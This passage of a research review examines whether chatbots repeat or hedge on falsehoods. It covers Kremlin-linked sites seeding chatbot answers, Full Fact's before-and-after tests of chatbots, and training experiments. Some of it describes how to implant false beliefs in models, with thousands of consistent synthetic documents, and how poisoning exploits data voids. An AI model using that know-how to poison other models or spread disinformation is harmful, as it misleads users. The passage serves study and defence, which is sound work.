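Alyukov and colleagues argue that if the Pravda network had successfully groomed the chatbots, its sites should have appeared for all types of prompt. They appeared only for narrow questions, where the chatbots had little else to cite. The researchers think the chatbots are unlikely to have made up the false answers, because several chatbots made errors on the same prompts and none cited an invented web address.

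This is reasonable evidence about search but weak evidence about training. A link shows what a search returned, and a model that had learned a Pravda story in training could repeat it without any link. Grooming can also exploit data voids. Osmanovic Thunström planted a falsehood, and it spread to chatbots because there was nothing reliable on the subject. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could do this, but they doubt that the Pravda network does, because its sites copy pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the topic.

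The false answers matter more to the refutation hypothesis than the links do. The article's main findings don't break them down by type of prompt, but the five obscure claims produced 160 answers. Even if all 21 false answers were among those, the chatbots avoided confirming an undebunked claim at least 87% of the time. That result doesn't fit a strong version of the hypothesis, in which only a refutation of the particular claim can prevent a false answer.

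A weaker version of the hypothesis could still fit this result. Some of the obscure claims were about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia, and a chatbot could have generalized from the many refutations of older stories about such laboratories. The researchers also coded each answer only as supporting the claim or not, so denials, expressions of doubt and evasions all counted as successes.

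Of the 34 answers that cited Pravda sites, four used the links to support a false claim. About two-thirds of the other 30 either cautioned that the claims were unverified or connected them to known disinformation outlets and campaigns. The rest presented the Pravda stories as some of several "conflicting reports". That wording is less committal, but a reader could easily conclude that the story had a fair chance of being true.

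NewsGuard's prompts also produced 160 answers in the audit, so by the same arithmetic at most 13% of them could have confirmed a false claim, compared with NewsGuard's 33%. Stricter coding probably explains some of the difference. But NewsGuard had published its report five weeks before the audit, which gave the chatbots a new page to find and their developers a reason to act. The rates may therefore also differ because NewsGuard tested the chatbots before a debunking appeared and the audit tested them afterward.

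### Full Fact's trial

In February 2026, the British fact-checking organization Full Fact began testing whether chatbots' answers change after it publishes a fact check. For each claim they were checking, its reporters wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask. They put the question to five models just before publishing their article and again afterward: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4.

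In the first five months, Full Fact logged 39 major errors, 33 from before an article debunking the claim appeared and 6 from after. One logged error can involve several models. Grok was involved in 23 of the 33 earlier errors, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest of the Gemini models, in 7. Full Fact doesn't report how many questions it asked, so these counts can't be converted to error rates.

| Subject | Errors before the article | Answers after the article |
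|---|---|---|
| AI-generated image of a window on a Ryanair flight | Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro called it real | All three corrected themselves |
| Green Party campaign video in Bengali | Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash took it for an election celebration | Both corrected themselves |
| AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II mission | Grok, ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro called it real | Grok corrected itself, but the two Gemini models didn't |
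| Fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant | Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash called it real | Grok still called it real |
| March in September 2025, presented as one in May 2026 | ChatGPT and all three Gemini models accepted the wrong date | Gemini 3.1 Pro still accepted it |
| Claim that Britain had banned New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani | Grok rejected the claim but attributed a false quotation to him | Grok dropped the quotation but denied that he was mayor |

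The best evidence that an article changed an answer comes from replies that cited the article. Grok and one of the Gemini models referred to Full Fact's articles when they debunked a fake image of burning ambulances and a story about the commentator Katie Hopkins confronting Muslim members of parliament. For those replies, at least, the model's input evidently included the refutation.

About four-fifths of the earlier errors concerned images or videos. Unlike with a written myth, a model may have to establish what a picture shows before it can judge the claim. A model can also be wrong by being too skeptical. Gemini 3.1 Pro dismissed real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated, both before and after the debunking article appeared. People had been sharing the footage with a false caption, so this answer would have made a reader cautious, but for a false reason.

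### The companies' objections

OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used their programming interfaces for developers, not the chatbots that most people use. OpenAI added that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images and videos themselves. If a model couldn't open a link, its error is weak evidence of how well it can recognize a fake. The error is still relevant to hedging, because ChatGPT called several fake images real when it could have replied that it couldn't see them.

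Google also described the Gemini models as out of date. That applies better to the two 2.5 models than to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which belonged to Google's latest generation at the time of the trial. Google retested the same claims on the Gemini website and found that Gemini "consistently debunked" them. But it did this after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, by which time the fact-checks were available to any chatbot that searched for them. The retest may show that the website is better at using published refutations, but it can't show how the website would have answered before they appeared. The social media company X did not respond when Full Fact asked about Grok's errors.

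### How much of the change is chance

Chatbots often give different answers to the same question, so some will go from wrong to right with no new information. In Alyukov and colleagues' audit of Kremlin claims, 17% of the pairs of answers Gemini 2.5 Flash gave to identical prompts disagreed about whether the false claim was true. The false answer should come first in half of these pairs, or 8.5% of all pairs. Gemini gave a false answer 13.5% of the time overall, so the chance that a false answer would be followed by a better one is about 8.5/13.5, or 63%, even though nobody published anything between the two.

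That figure comes from a small number of answers to different questions, so it can't be applied directly to Full Fact's trial. It does show that a chatbot correcting its answer after an article appears is weak evidence on its own that the article caused the change, particularly for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which both studies used. To test for that effect, the researchers would need to ask each question many times before and after publication. They would also need to track some false claims over the same period without publishing a fact-check, because other outlets may debunk a claim in the meantime and developers may update their models.

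Such a trial should also include true claims, because a chatbot that became more likely to call any picture fake would appear to improve if tested only on fakes.

### Why search results differ from training text

A debunking article can change a chatbot's answer only if the chatbot finds it. For *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues at Stanford University and the company Together AI asked six models with web search about the news. The models were weakest at finding the relevant report. This could explain why Grok kept calling some fake pictures real after Full Fact published its articles about them.

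A model may also search without giving the results much weight. According to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, a 2026 study found that on established tests, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and other leading models mostly used the web to confirm answers they already had. Their search performance dropped sharply when they had to go beyond what they knew. If they treat false beliefs the same way, a falsehood a model learned in training will be harder to correct through search than one it has never encountered. None of these studies tested that, and it would be a useful addition to Full Fact's design, which deals almost entirely with recent rumors.

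When search works, a single page can be enough to change a chatbot's answer, whereas one fact-check among billions of pages of training text would probably have little effect. A chatbot that changes its answer after reading one new article therefore doesn't confirm the refutation hypothesis, which is about training text. For a chatbot with search, the earlier regression would work better with a variable for whether the search returned a refutation than with a count of all the refutations on the web.

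The user's wording also matters more when a chatbot searches the web. A model trains on whatever its developer has collected, but a search engine looks for pages that match the question. Someone who asks about a laboratory using the names and figures in a Pravda story is likely to get that story back, while a broader question about the same laboratories would bring up articles that debunk the general claim. People who have already read the falsehood in detail are therefore the most likely to receive the unreliable page.

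Deleting a page changes what a chatbot can find by searching, but not what its model has already learned. After the preprint server took down the bixonimania papers, chatbots could no longer find them there. Any model that had already learned about the disease from those papers could still describe the symptoms with search switched off.

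## Training experiments with false and refuted text

Most of the evidence on hedging comes from claims that differed in other ways besides how often people had refuted them. Researchers can avoid this problem by controlling the training text, as Kandpal and colleagues did when they deleted documents about certain facts. If two models train on texts that differ only in the number of refutations, any difference in their answers must be due to the refutations or to chance.

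Nobody seems to have done exactly this for refutations and hedges. Researchers have instead varied how often the text gives a wrong answer, whether the errors follow a pattern, which source makes a claim, and whether the text labels it as false.

### Right and wrong answers in equal numbers

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Konstantin Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one, and nothing in the text indicated which was correct.

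In one version, the errors were random. For example, 3(2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15, but a wrong solution might give 2x + 11. In the other version, the errors came from one false rule for each type of problem, so every similar problem had the same kind of mistake. One such rule is to multiply only the first term in the brackets, which turns 3(2x + 5) into 6x + 5 and gives the answer 2x + 5.

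Krestnikov then compared the probability a model gave to the right solution with the total it gave to all the wrong solutions his error generator could have written:

share = P(right) / (P(right) + P(wrong₁) + P(wrong₂) + …)

A model that only copies frequencies scores exactly 50%. Its training data contains one right and one wrong solution to each problem, so it gives half of the probability to the right solution and half to wrong ones. If it is uncertain which wrong solution appeared, it may divide that second half among several, but they still add up to half.

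| Parameters | Share against random errors | Pairwise accuracy, same errors | Share against one false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

Only the largest of these models favored right answers over random errors. Small models also assign some probability to wrong answers that never appeared in training, so the low shares for the smaller ones don't mean that they preferred errors. In a related test with no errors in the training text, where the share should be 100%, the largest model scored 99.7% and the smallest 64.1%.

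Right answers had no advantage over answers that followed a single false rule at any model size. Their shares were a little below 50%, mostly because the wrong solutions were shorter on average and shorter texts get more probability. When Krestnikov used only problems whose two solutions were equally long, the shares were 46.7% to 49.3%. He also trained models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters on a larger set of problems. The right answers' shares were then 54.5% to 56.8% against random errors and 49.3% to 50.7% against one false rule.

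The models therefore seem to have filtered out errors they couldn't predict, whereas a false rule is as easy to learn as a true one. Krestnikov tested this by letting one digit in the problem determine which wrong answer appeared. The share of right answers fell from about 55% to about 43%. The drop might partly reflect less confidence in the right answer, which the models still gave more probability than the wrong answer that the digit selected.

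### Why pairwise accuracy overstates the preference

Experiments with contradictory text usually compare the right answer with one wrong answer and count how often the model gives the right one more probability. By this measure, even the smallest model seems to favor true answers, with a pairwise accuracy of 71.7%.

Pairwise accuracy can overstate a model's preference for right answers because each problem has one right answer and, in this experiment, an average of 12 possible random errors. A model that copies the frequencies in its training data, but hasn't memorized which error appeared, might give 50% of the probability to the right answer and about 4% to each error. The right answer would then win every pairwise comparison, even though the wrong answers together were just as probable. At 86 million parameters, pairwise accuracy was 37.4 points above chance, while the right answer's share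 of the probability was only 9 points above chance, so the pairwise measure overstated the preference about fourfold.

Krestnikov confirmed the problem by varying the number of false rules. With one false rule for each type of problem, the smallest model's pairwise accuracy was 47%. With two, chosen between at random for each problem, accuracy rose to 79%, but the share stayed at 48%. In an earlier version of the paper, he presented this rise as evidence of a preference for truth, but he later withdrew the claim.

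The same problem could affect any test in which a model chooses between a true claim and one of many possible false ones. A model may reject a randomly chosen wrong date only because that date never appeared in its training text, so the test provides little evidence about whether the model would reject a wrong date that did appear.

### When wrong answers outnumber right ones

In another experiment, Krestnikov gave each problem one right solution and up to four random wrong ones. The table shows the results for models with 86 million parameters, on a slightly broader set of problems.

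| Wrong solutions for each right one | Share if the model copied frequencies | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% |

The right answers were still more probable than their frequency alone would make them, but they no longer had most of the probability. So a model can discount scattered errors and still give a wrong answer more than half the time.

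When the errors followed one false rule, the models preferred whichever answer was more common. The smallest model preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions were wrong, and in 90% of pairs when 80% were wrong. Pairwise comparison is fair here because each problem has only one possible wrong answer.

Krestnikov found something similar in ordinary prose. He took 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs and replaced names consistently in half of the training text, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". On new paragraphs, the models preferred the original version only 46 to 49% of the time. If the same holds for larger models, they will not prefer the truth to a coherent falsehood that their training text asserts equally often.

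A model may have even less evidence against an unrefuted falsehood. The training data in these experiments always included the right answer, but a local history may be the only source for a library's opening date. The true date also can't be worked out from a rule, as the answer to an equation can.

Two further results give more support to the falsity hypothesis. In one variation, a false rule changed only the first multiplication in a calculation and left the later steps correct. Right answers then received 55.6% of the probability at 86 million parameters, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this exception. In another variation, he added checks from other areas of mathematics to problems with a consistent false rule. Models preferred the right answer in 61 to 71% of pairs, compared with 47 to 51% without the checks. Like the engineer's birth year in the bridge example, these checks could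 expose an error without any document refuting it. But he measured only pairwise accuracy in that test, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Implanting a falsehood in a finished model

Krestnikov's models are far too small to hold a conversation. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used a full-sized chatbot, Llama 3.3 70B. They fine-tuned it, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller collection of text. For each of 24 false claims, they had another model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, set in a world where the claim was true. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and trained a separate copy of Llama on each mixture.

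A model could learn to repeat a sentence without using it for anything else, so the researchers measured "belief depth" in three ways. One false claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.

- **Generality:** They gave the model tasks that depended on the claim indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Robustness:** They told the model that it had been trained on something false, asked it to find errors in a text containing the claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns.
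- **Internal activity:** They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to distinguish true statements from false ones by the model's internal activity, and checked how the probes classified the implanted claim.

Most implanted claims passed the behavioral tests, and extra reasoning made little difference. In one example, Qwen3-32B's output mentioned that 350°F was common advice, but its final answer was still 450°F.

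The claims that were hard to implant were those that contradict basic knowledge. The table lists the four categories, and its last column comes from a stricter test on a smaller Llama model, using probes trained specifically to find implanted falsehoods.

| Kind of falsehood | Example | Withstood challenges? | Could probes identify it as false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Mostly | No |
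| Event before the cutoff | Golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Mostly | In two of five cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly | Yes |
| Contradicts basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often not | Yes |

The false claims about events after the cutoff are closest to unrefuted falsehoods, because the model's earlier training text contained nothing that contradicted them. They were also the ones the probes could never distinguish from facts. A model that hedges in response to an internal signal of falsity may have no such signal for these claims.

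Training on documents that asserted a falsehood also made models less likely to refuse questions about it, much as a familiar name can suppress a refusal. When Slocum and colleagues asked open questions about these events, the original model declined about 50% of the time, saying that the event came after its cutoff, while the fine-tuned models declined only about 20% of the time.

The gravity example supports the falsity hypothesis better. Presumably few documents deny that gravity follows an inverse cube law, but many state the inverse square law, so the resistance probably came from a conflict with what the model had already learned. The resistance was also inconsistent. The model used the false law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text containing it. Across all 24 claims, the probability that the original model gave to the false version explained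 about 60% of the variation in most measures of success.

### Why consistency mattered more than credibility

Slocum and colleagues also varied the documents to find out what made them effective. They started with documents that contradicted the invented story in places, mentioned the false claim only vaguely and contained obvious placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Removing the contradictions or stating the claim more directly made the documents much more effective, while making them more realistic helped far less.

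The researchers varied the apparent credibility of the sources by attributing the claims to well-known people and institutions, to fictional ones, or to nobody, and this made almost no difference. Replacing technical language with everyday wording weakened the effect on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic.

They don't establish why. A likely reason is that consistent documents all train the model toward the same answer, while inconsistent ones train it toward different answers. An institution's name gives the model no reason to reject a claim that no other document in the collection disputes. This is worrying for unrefuted falsehoods that many websites copy from one another, since the copies all agree.

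These experiments may exaggerate how easily a model learns a falsehood. The implanted claims usually took effect after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, far more than would mention a small-town library. Those documents also came last in training. On the other hand, few documents would contradict a false claim about the library, which could make it easier to learn.

The results provide little evidence about hedging, because the researchers had another model judge whether each reply agreed with the false or the true version, and discarded ambiguous replies. But their method would suit a direct test of the refutation hypothesis. A researcher could hold fixed the number of documents that assert a claim, vary the number of refutations from zero to several thousand, do the same for true claims, and count the hedges.

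### Whether models learn which sources to trust

In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when credible and dubious sources contradict each other, which Slocum and colleagues did not do. They invented 1,000 people and two contradictory sets of facts about each. They then trained Llama 2 7B on five short biographies that gave one version in the style of a newspaper and five that gave the other in the style of a novel. The model gave the newspaper version more probability in 63.9% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no preference. In a similar experiment, it favored facts from text with good spelling over facts from text with poor spelling in 59.5% of comparisons.

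Li and colleagues suggest that models favor a style because texts in that style usually agree with other texts. To test this, they trained a model on conflicting biographies attributed to two groups of made-up newspapers. For some of the people, additional texts without a named source mostly supported one group's version. The model came to favor that group's claims even about people for whom no additional text supported either version. When the additional texts supported both groups equally, the model had almost no preference.

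A model can therefore learn to discount a source that no document calls unreliable. But it does so by learning which sources agree with the majority, which helps only when the majority is right. This could also make the model more likely to accept an unrefuted falsehood, such as a wrong date in an otherwise accurate local history.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found a similar effect when only a random string of letters identified each source. They trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on statements that a made-up alias stood for a famous person, such as Cleopatra, and on questions and answers about the alias. Statements marked with one string always fit the answers, and those marked with another never did. They then trained it on statements about new aliases, without questions.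 When tested on the new aliases, the model relied more on statements marked with the reliable string.

The difference was small but statistically significant. However, when asked directly whom an alias stood for, the model did better on statements marked with a completely new string than on those marked with the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues couldn't explain this exception.

*Taken out of context* (2023) reports a related experiment that trained models on conflicting descriptions of fictional chatbots from news sources of different reliability. In every condition, the models learned to give the more reliable source's answer.

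To recognize a falsehood that nobody has refuted, a model would have to judge it by how reliable its source is on other subjects. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) tested whether small models could do this by training them on equations from invented sources. Each operation had a true meaning, such as addition, and a false one, such as subtraction. When some sources were right about nearly every operation and others were wrong about nearly every one, the models could predict whether a source would be right about an operation they had never seen it use. They couldn't do so reliably when each source was right about different operations. Real writers probably fall somewhere between these two cases, since a careful local historian may still repeat medical myths.

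A model may also fail to act on what it has learned about a source. *Learn2Discern*, a benchmark described in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), distinguishes between misjudging a source and judging it correctly but not using that judgment. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), models had to summarize two documents while ignoring the unreliable one. When the reliable source was Reuters, the other document influenced 43% of Llama 3.3 70B's summaries, 29% of GPT-4o's and 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Both documents were in the prompt, so the results are only indirect evidence about how models treat sources in training text.

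### Training on true answers to misleading questions

If models learn each refutation separately, training them on corrected falsehoods should help them reject only those falsehoods. A model that can distinguish true claims from false ones more generally should also get better at rejecting false claims that weren't in the training data, without rejecting more true ones.

Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the questions in TruthfulQA. On the other 164 questions, the share of truthful replies rose from 39% to 74% according to an automatic grader, and from 32% to 58% according to human graders. When they left whole categories out of the training, such as conspiracy theories and superstitions, Alpaca improved on those too. Training on ordinary trivia didn't help, so practice in answering questions doesn't alone explain the improvement.

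The improvement barely extended to 83 questions about misconceptions from another collection, where truthful replies rose from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that "no" is often the correct answer in TruthfulQA. Alpaca may partly have learned to contradict the question, which would fit Namjoo and colleagues' finding that many of the test's true answers can be identified by their negation.

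Even real improvement on the held-back questions wouldn't show that Alpaca could identify an unrefuted falsehood. Those questions also concern well-known misconceptions, so its pretraining data probably included refutations of them. Fine-tuning may have taught it to repeat the refutations instead of the myths.

Training on obvious falsehoods could also teach a model to reject whatever sounds false. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested this by giving models examples of claims that are plainly true or false, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan". The models then had to judge common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. As pretraining continued, the models switched back and forth between tracking what was true and tracking what sounded true. A model that tracks what sounds true would miss any falsehood that sounds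 ordinary.

### "Immunizing" a model with labeled falsehoods

Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, propose adding falsehoods to the fine-tuning text, each labeled as false and paired with a correction. They recommend that these labeled falsehoods make up 5 to 10% of the text. The idea comes from psychological research in which people resist misinformation better after seeing a weakened form of it.

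They tested this by training four small models on a mix of ordinary questions and answers and 1,611 claims that fact-checkers had rejected, which made up 5% of the training data. The models' average rejection rate on 200 false claims not used in training rose from 45.8% to 76.0%. The table shows how the dose of these claims affected one of the models, Mistral 7B. The last column is its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

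| Labeled falsehoods in the fine-tuning text | Unseen false claims rejected | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 58.4 |
| 2% | 64.5% | 58.2 |
| 5% | 79.0% | 57.9 |
| 10% | 83.5% | 57.1 |
| 20% | 85.0% | 55.2 |

Rejection also spread across subjects. After training only on health falsehoods, a model rejected 84.2% of unseen false claims about health, 68.5% about science and 61.8% about politics. Raza and colleagues don't give the rates for each subject before training, so we can't tell how much of this rejection came from the training.

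The biggest weakness is that Raza and colleagues don't report how often the models rejected true claims. All the claims they added to the training text were false, so a model could score well by learning to reject anything that looks like a claim. They do mention the risk that a model trained on health misinformation might refuse to discuss vaccines at all.

The test claims also seem to come from fact-checkers, so the models could have learned refutations of them in pretraining. A fairer test would use newly invented falsehoods and true claims written in the same style.

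### Training models not to act on false notices

In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) include the missing comparison with genuine information, but they measure actions instead of hedges. They trained two small models on 249 false notices, each paired with a refusal, and 249 genuine notices, each paired with the correct action. The notices requested things like payments or schedule changes. Control models got the same amount of training on genuine notices only.

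They then tested the models on 204 real attacks, adapted from fact-checked claims and scam text messages, and on 203 genuine requests. In half the tests, the model first had to rate how credible the notice was. The table compares the control models with those that also trained on false notices.

| Model | Rated credibility first? | Harmful actions, control | Harmful actions, trained on false notices | Genuine requests completed, control | Genuine requests completed, trained on false notices |
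|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 97.2% | 27.3% | 99.5% | 96.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 97.9% | 70.9% | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Yes | 98.7% | 15.5% | 99.3% | 83.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | No | 98.7% | 43.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% |

Of these experiments, this one gives the best evidence that training on labeled falsehoods can carry over to new ones. The models still carried out most genuine requests, so they hadn't simply learned to refuse everything. But they may have learned to recognize typical signs of a scam, which most unrefuted falsehoods lack.

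Much of the protection depended on asking for a rating first, which someone who forwards a false notice to a chatbot is unlikely to do. Without that step, Llama's improvement varied so much between training runs that it might be due to chance.

Models' stated doubts also didn't reliably predict their actions. Before any such training, five models carried out the harmful request in 27 to 99% of cases where they had rated the notice untrustworthy. Kanaan and colleagues didn't record whether a model added a warning when it acted, so the models may have hedged in some of these cases.

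Their real attacks could support a more direct test of the refutation hypothesis. The attacks include 104 claims that fact-checkers had refuted and 100 scam texts. Hardly anyone publishes a refutation of an individual scam text. The main results for the trained models combine the two groups. Separate figures would show whether the training helped as much with the scam texts as with the claims, although the comparison would need to allow for the scam texts' more obvious signs of fraud.

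## Repetition, correction and belief in people

Since the 1970s, psychologists have run experiments that control which claims people read and how often. Their best-known finding about repetition is the illusory truth effect, in which familiar statements seem truer. That finding is about repeated assertions, and repeated refutations may affect belief quite differently.

### The original experiment and later estimates

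Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, gave people 60 statements and had them rate their confidence that each one was true or false. All were plausible, but few college students would have known whether they were true. One true statement was that lithium is the lightest metal, and one false statement was that the People's Republic of China was founded in 1947 (it was founded in 1949). Participants rated statements in three sessions, two weeks apart, and some statements appeared in every session. Participants grew more confident that these repeated statements were true, whether or not they were, and their ratings of the other statements didn't change.

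*The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010), a meta-analysis of 51 studies, reports two measures of the effect. People's truth ratings of the same statement rose by an average of 0.39 standard deviations from the first rating to the second. Within a single session, repeated statements received ratings 0.53 standard deviations higher than new ones.

Averages like these may be too high, because studies that find nothing often go unpublished. In one review of this research, 96% of the studies found a statistically significant effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. The corrected estimate is 0.37 (95% interval 0.30 to 0.44). The effect varied a lot between studies. It was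 0.41 for ordinary statements such as trivia and 0.17 for news headlines. It was 0.33 for false statements and 0.46 for true ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

The effect also lasts for at least a month. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, found it immediately, a day, a week and a month after people first read the statements. More repetitions strengthen it. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times, and truth ratings kept rising, though each extra repetition added less than the one before.

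Repetition seems to increase belief in conspiracy theories about as much as belief in trivia. In a replication published in January 2026, *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, the effect was 0.18 for conspiracy statements and 0.26 for trivia, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### Ease of reading as a sign of truth

The usual explanation is fluency, the ease with which a person processes a statement. People process a statement more easily the second time they read it, often without remembering the first time, and treat that ease as a sign that the statement is true.

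If this is right, anything else that makes a statement easier to process should make it seem truer. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) describes several experiments that support this. People more often accepted statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" when the text contrasted strongly with its background, and they found "Birds of a feather flock together" more convincing than "Birds of a feather flock conjointly".

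People can unlearn the tendency to believe statements that are easy to process. In an experiment by Unkelbach, participants practiced on statements whose truth they already knew. For one group, the easy-to-read statements were all false and the hard-to-read ones were all true. These participants were then less likely to believe new statements that were easy to read. The reversal carried over to repetition, so familiar statements seemed less true to them than unfamiliar ones.

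Ye and colleagues also discuss the referential theory, an alternative to the fluency explanation. It holds that repetition strengthens the connections in memory between the things a statement mentions, and that people judge a statement by how well those connections fit together. Both explanations can be right, but the referential theory more easily explains why repetition does little to make absurd claims more believable, since their parts don't fit together no matter how often someone reads them.

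### When repetition is a reasonable cue

Reber and Unkelbach argue that trusting familiar statements is reasonable as long as most of the statements a person meets are true. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that a familiar statement is true:

p(true | familiar) = p(familiar | true) · p(true) / [p(familiar | true) · p(true) + p(familiar | false) · p(false)]

Suppose someone has read 1,000 statements about local history, 900 true and 100 false. Some of the statements recur often enough to become familiar. The table shows what happens if true and false statements recur equally often, if true ones recur more often, and if false ones recur more often.

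| | True statements that become familiar | False statements that become familiar | Chance that a familiar statement is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal repetition | 20% (180) | 20% (20) | 90% |
| Truths recur more | 20% (180) | 5% (5) | 97% |
| Falsehoods recur more | 5% (45) | 60% (60) | 43% |

Reber and Unkelbach's main calculation assumes that exposure makes true and false statements equally fluent. If both are repeated equally often, familiar and unfamiliar statements are each true 90% of the time. The calculation therefore justifies believing most of what one has read, but familiarity doesn't help identify the errors. Confidence can likewise be well calibrated without discriminating between true and false statements.

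They also give a reason to expect true claims to recur more often than false ones. The Great Pyramid has one correct present height, which they give as 138.75 meters, but there are countless wrong figures a writer could give. Writers who make independent mistakes will rarely make the same one, so the correct figure should come up most often.

That argument fails once a falsehood becomes established, as when several guidebooks copy the same wrong date from one another. At the rates in the last row of the table, someone who believed every familiar statement would do worse than someone flipping a coin. Familiarity is therefore least reliable as a cue to truth for widely copied falsehoods that nobody has refuted.

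People rely only partly on familiarity. In one experiment, 71 students judged about 59% of the statements they had seen before to be true. If 90% of familiar statements are true, people who accept a random 60% of them are right 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of the time, while people who accept all of them are right 90% of the time.

Nobody has measured what share of the statements people come across is true. Reber and Unkelbach cite a study that found errors in less than 2% of the cancer information it checked on Wikipedia and in a professional database, but people also get information from much less careful sources.

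### Whether knowledge protects people

In 2015, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues found that repetition made false statements seem truer even to people who could later pick out the right answer. Those people accepted false statements about 40% of the time. Researchers had long assumed that repetition matters only when people don't know the answer. The test included statements that contradicted common knowledge, such as one that gave "chemosynthesis" as the process by which plants make their food.

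Fazio and colleagues compared two models of how people decide. In one, people search their memory first and rely on familiarity only if they find nothing. In the other, familiarity can settle the matter before people consult what they know. If K is the chance of retrieving the right answer, F the chance that familiarity decides, and G the chance of guessing "true", the probability of accepting a false statement is:

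- knowledge first: (1 − K) · [F + (1 − F) · G]
- familiarity first: F + (1 − F) · (1 − K) · G

Suppose a person has an 80% chance of knowing that a claim is false and a 50% chance of guessing "true" when they have nothing else to go on, and repetition raises their chance of relying on familiarity from 0 to 20%. If they consult knowledge first, repetition raises their acceptance of the falsehood from 10% to 12%. If they rely on familiarity first, it raises acceptance from 10% to 28%. The familiarity-first model fitted Fazio and colleagues' data better.

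*Rethinking Knowledge’s Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) challenges this conclusion. It reanalyzed seven earlier datasets, allowing for falsehoods to be harder to recognize than truths are to confirm, and found that the two models then fit about equally well. In a new experiment with 198 people, the repetition effect was 0.37 for true statements, 0.25 for plausible false ones and 0.17 for implausible false ones. The knowledge-first model fit these results much better. In a second experiment, a helpful hint before each statement made people more accurate but did not shrink the repetition effect. Knowledge seems to limit the effect without removing it. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* also found the effect among people whose own views contradict the claims.

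The effect of repetition may disappear for absurd claims. In *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News* (2018), Pennycook, Cannon and Rand had 409 people rate how interesting some statements were, then rate the accuracy of those statements and new ones from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true).

| Kind of statement | Example | Rating if new | Rating if seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
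| Absurd | The earth is a perfect square | 1.11 | 1.13 |
| False and obscure | Angel Falls is in Brazil | 3.39 | 3.77 |
| True and obscure | Billy the Kid's last name was Bonney | 3.79 | 4.12 |

People hardly need a refutation to reject the claim that the earth is square, because it conflicts with so much else they know. But on first reading, they rated obscure falsehoods only a little lower than obscure truths. Falsehoods they had seen once before scored 3.77, almost the same as truths they were seeing for the first time.

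### False headlines and warning labels

In a second experiment, Pennycook and colleagues used real and fake political news headlines formatted as Facebook posts. The 949 participants first said whether they would share each of six real and six fake headlines. Half of them saw the fake headlines at this stage with the label "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". A few minutes later, all participants rated the accuracy of those twelve headlines and twelve new ones on a scale from 1 to 4.

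Seeing the fake headlines once before raised their average accuracy rating from 1.65 to 1.77. The change was small, but the number of participants who on average rated the fake headlines as accurate rose from 38 to 73. The effect also appeared for headlines that went against a participant's politics, and it persisted in another experiment with a one-week delay.

The next table gives the ratings of fake headlines, averaged over those that suited and those that opposed the participants' politics.

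| Labels in the first stage | New fake headlines | Fake headlines seen before |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 1.83 |
| "Disputed" | 1.61 | 1.71 |

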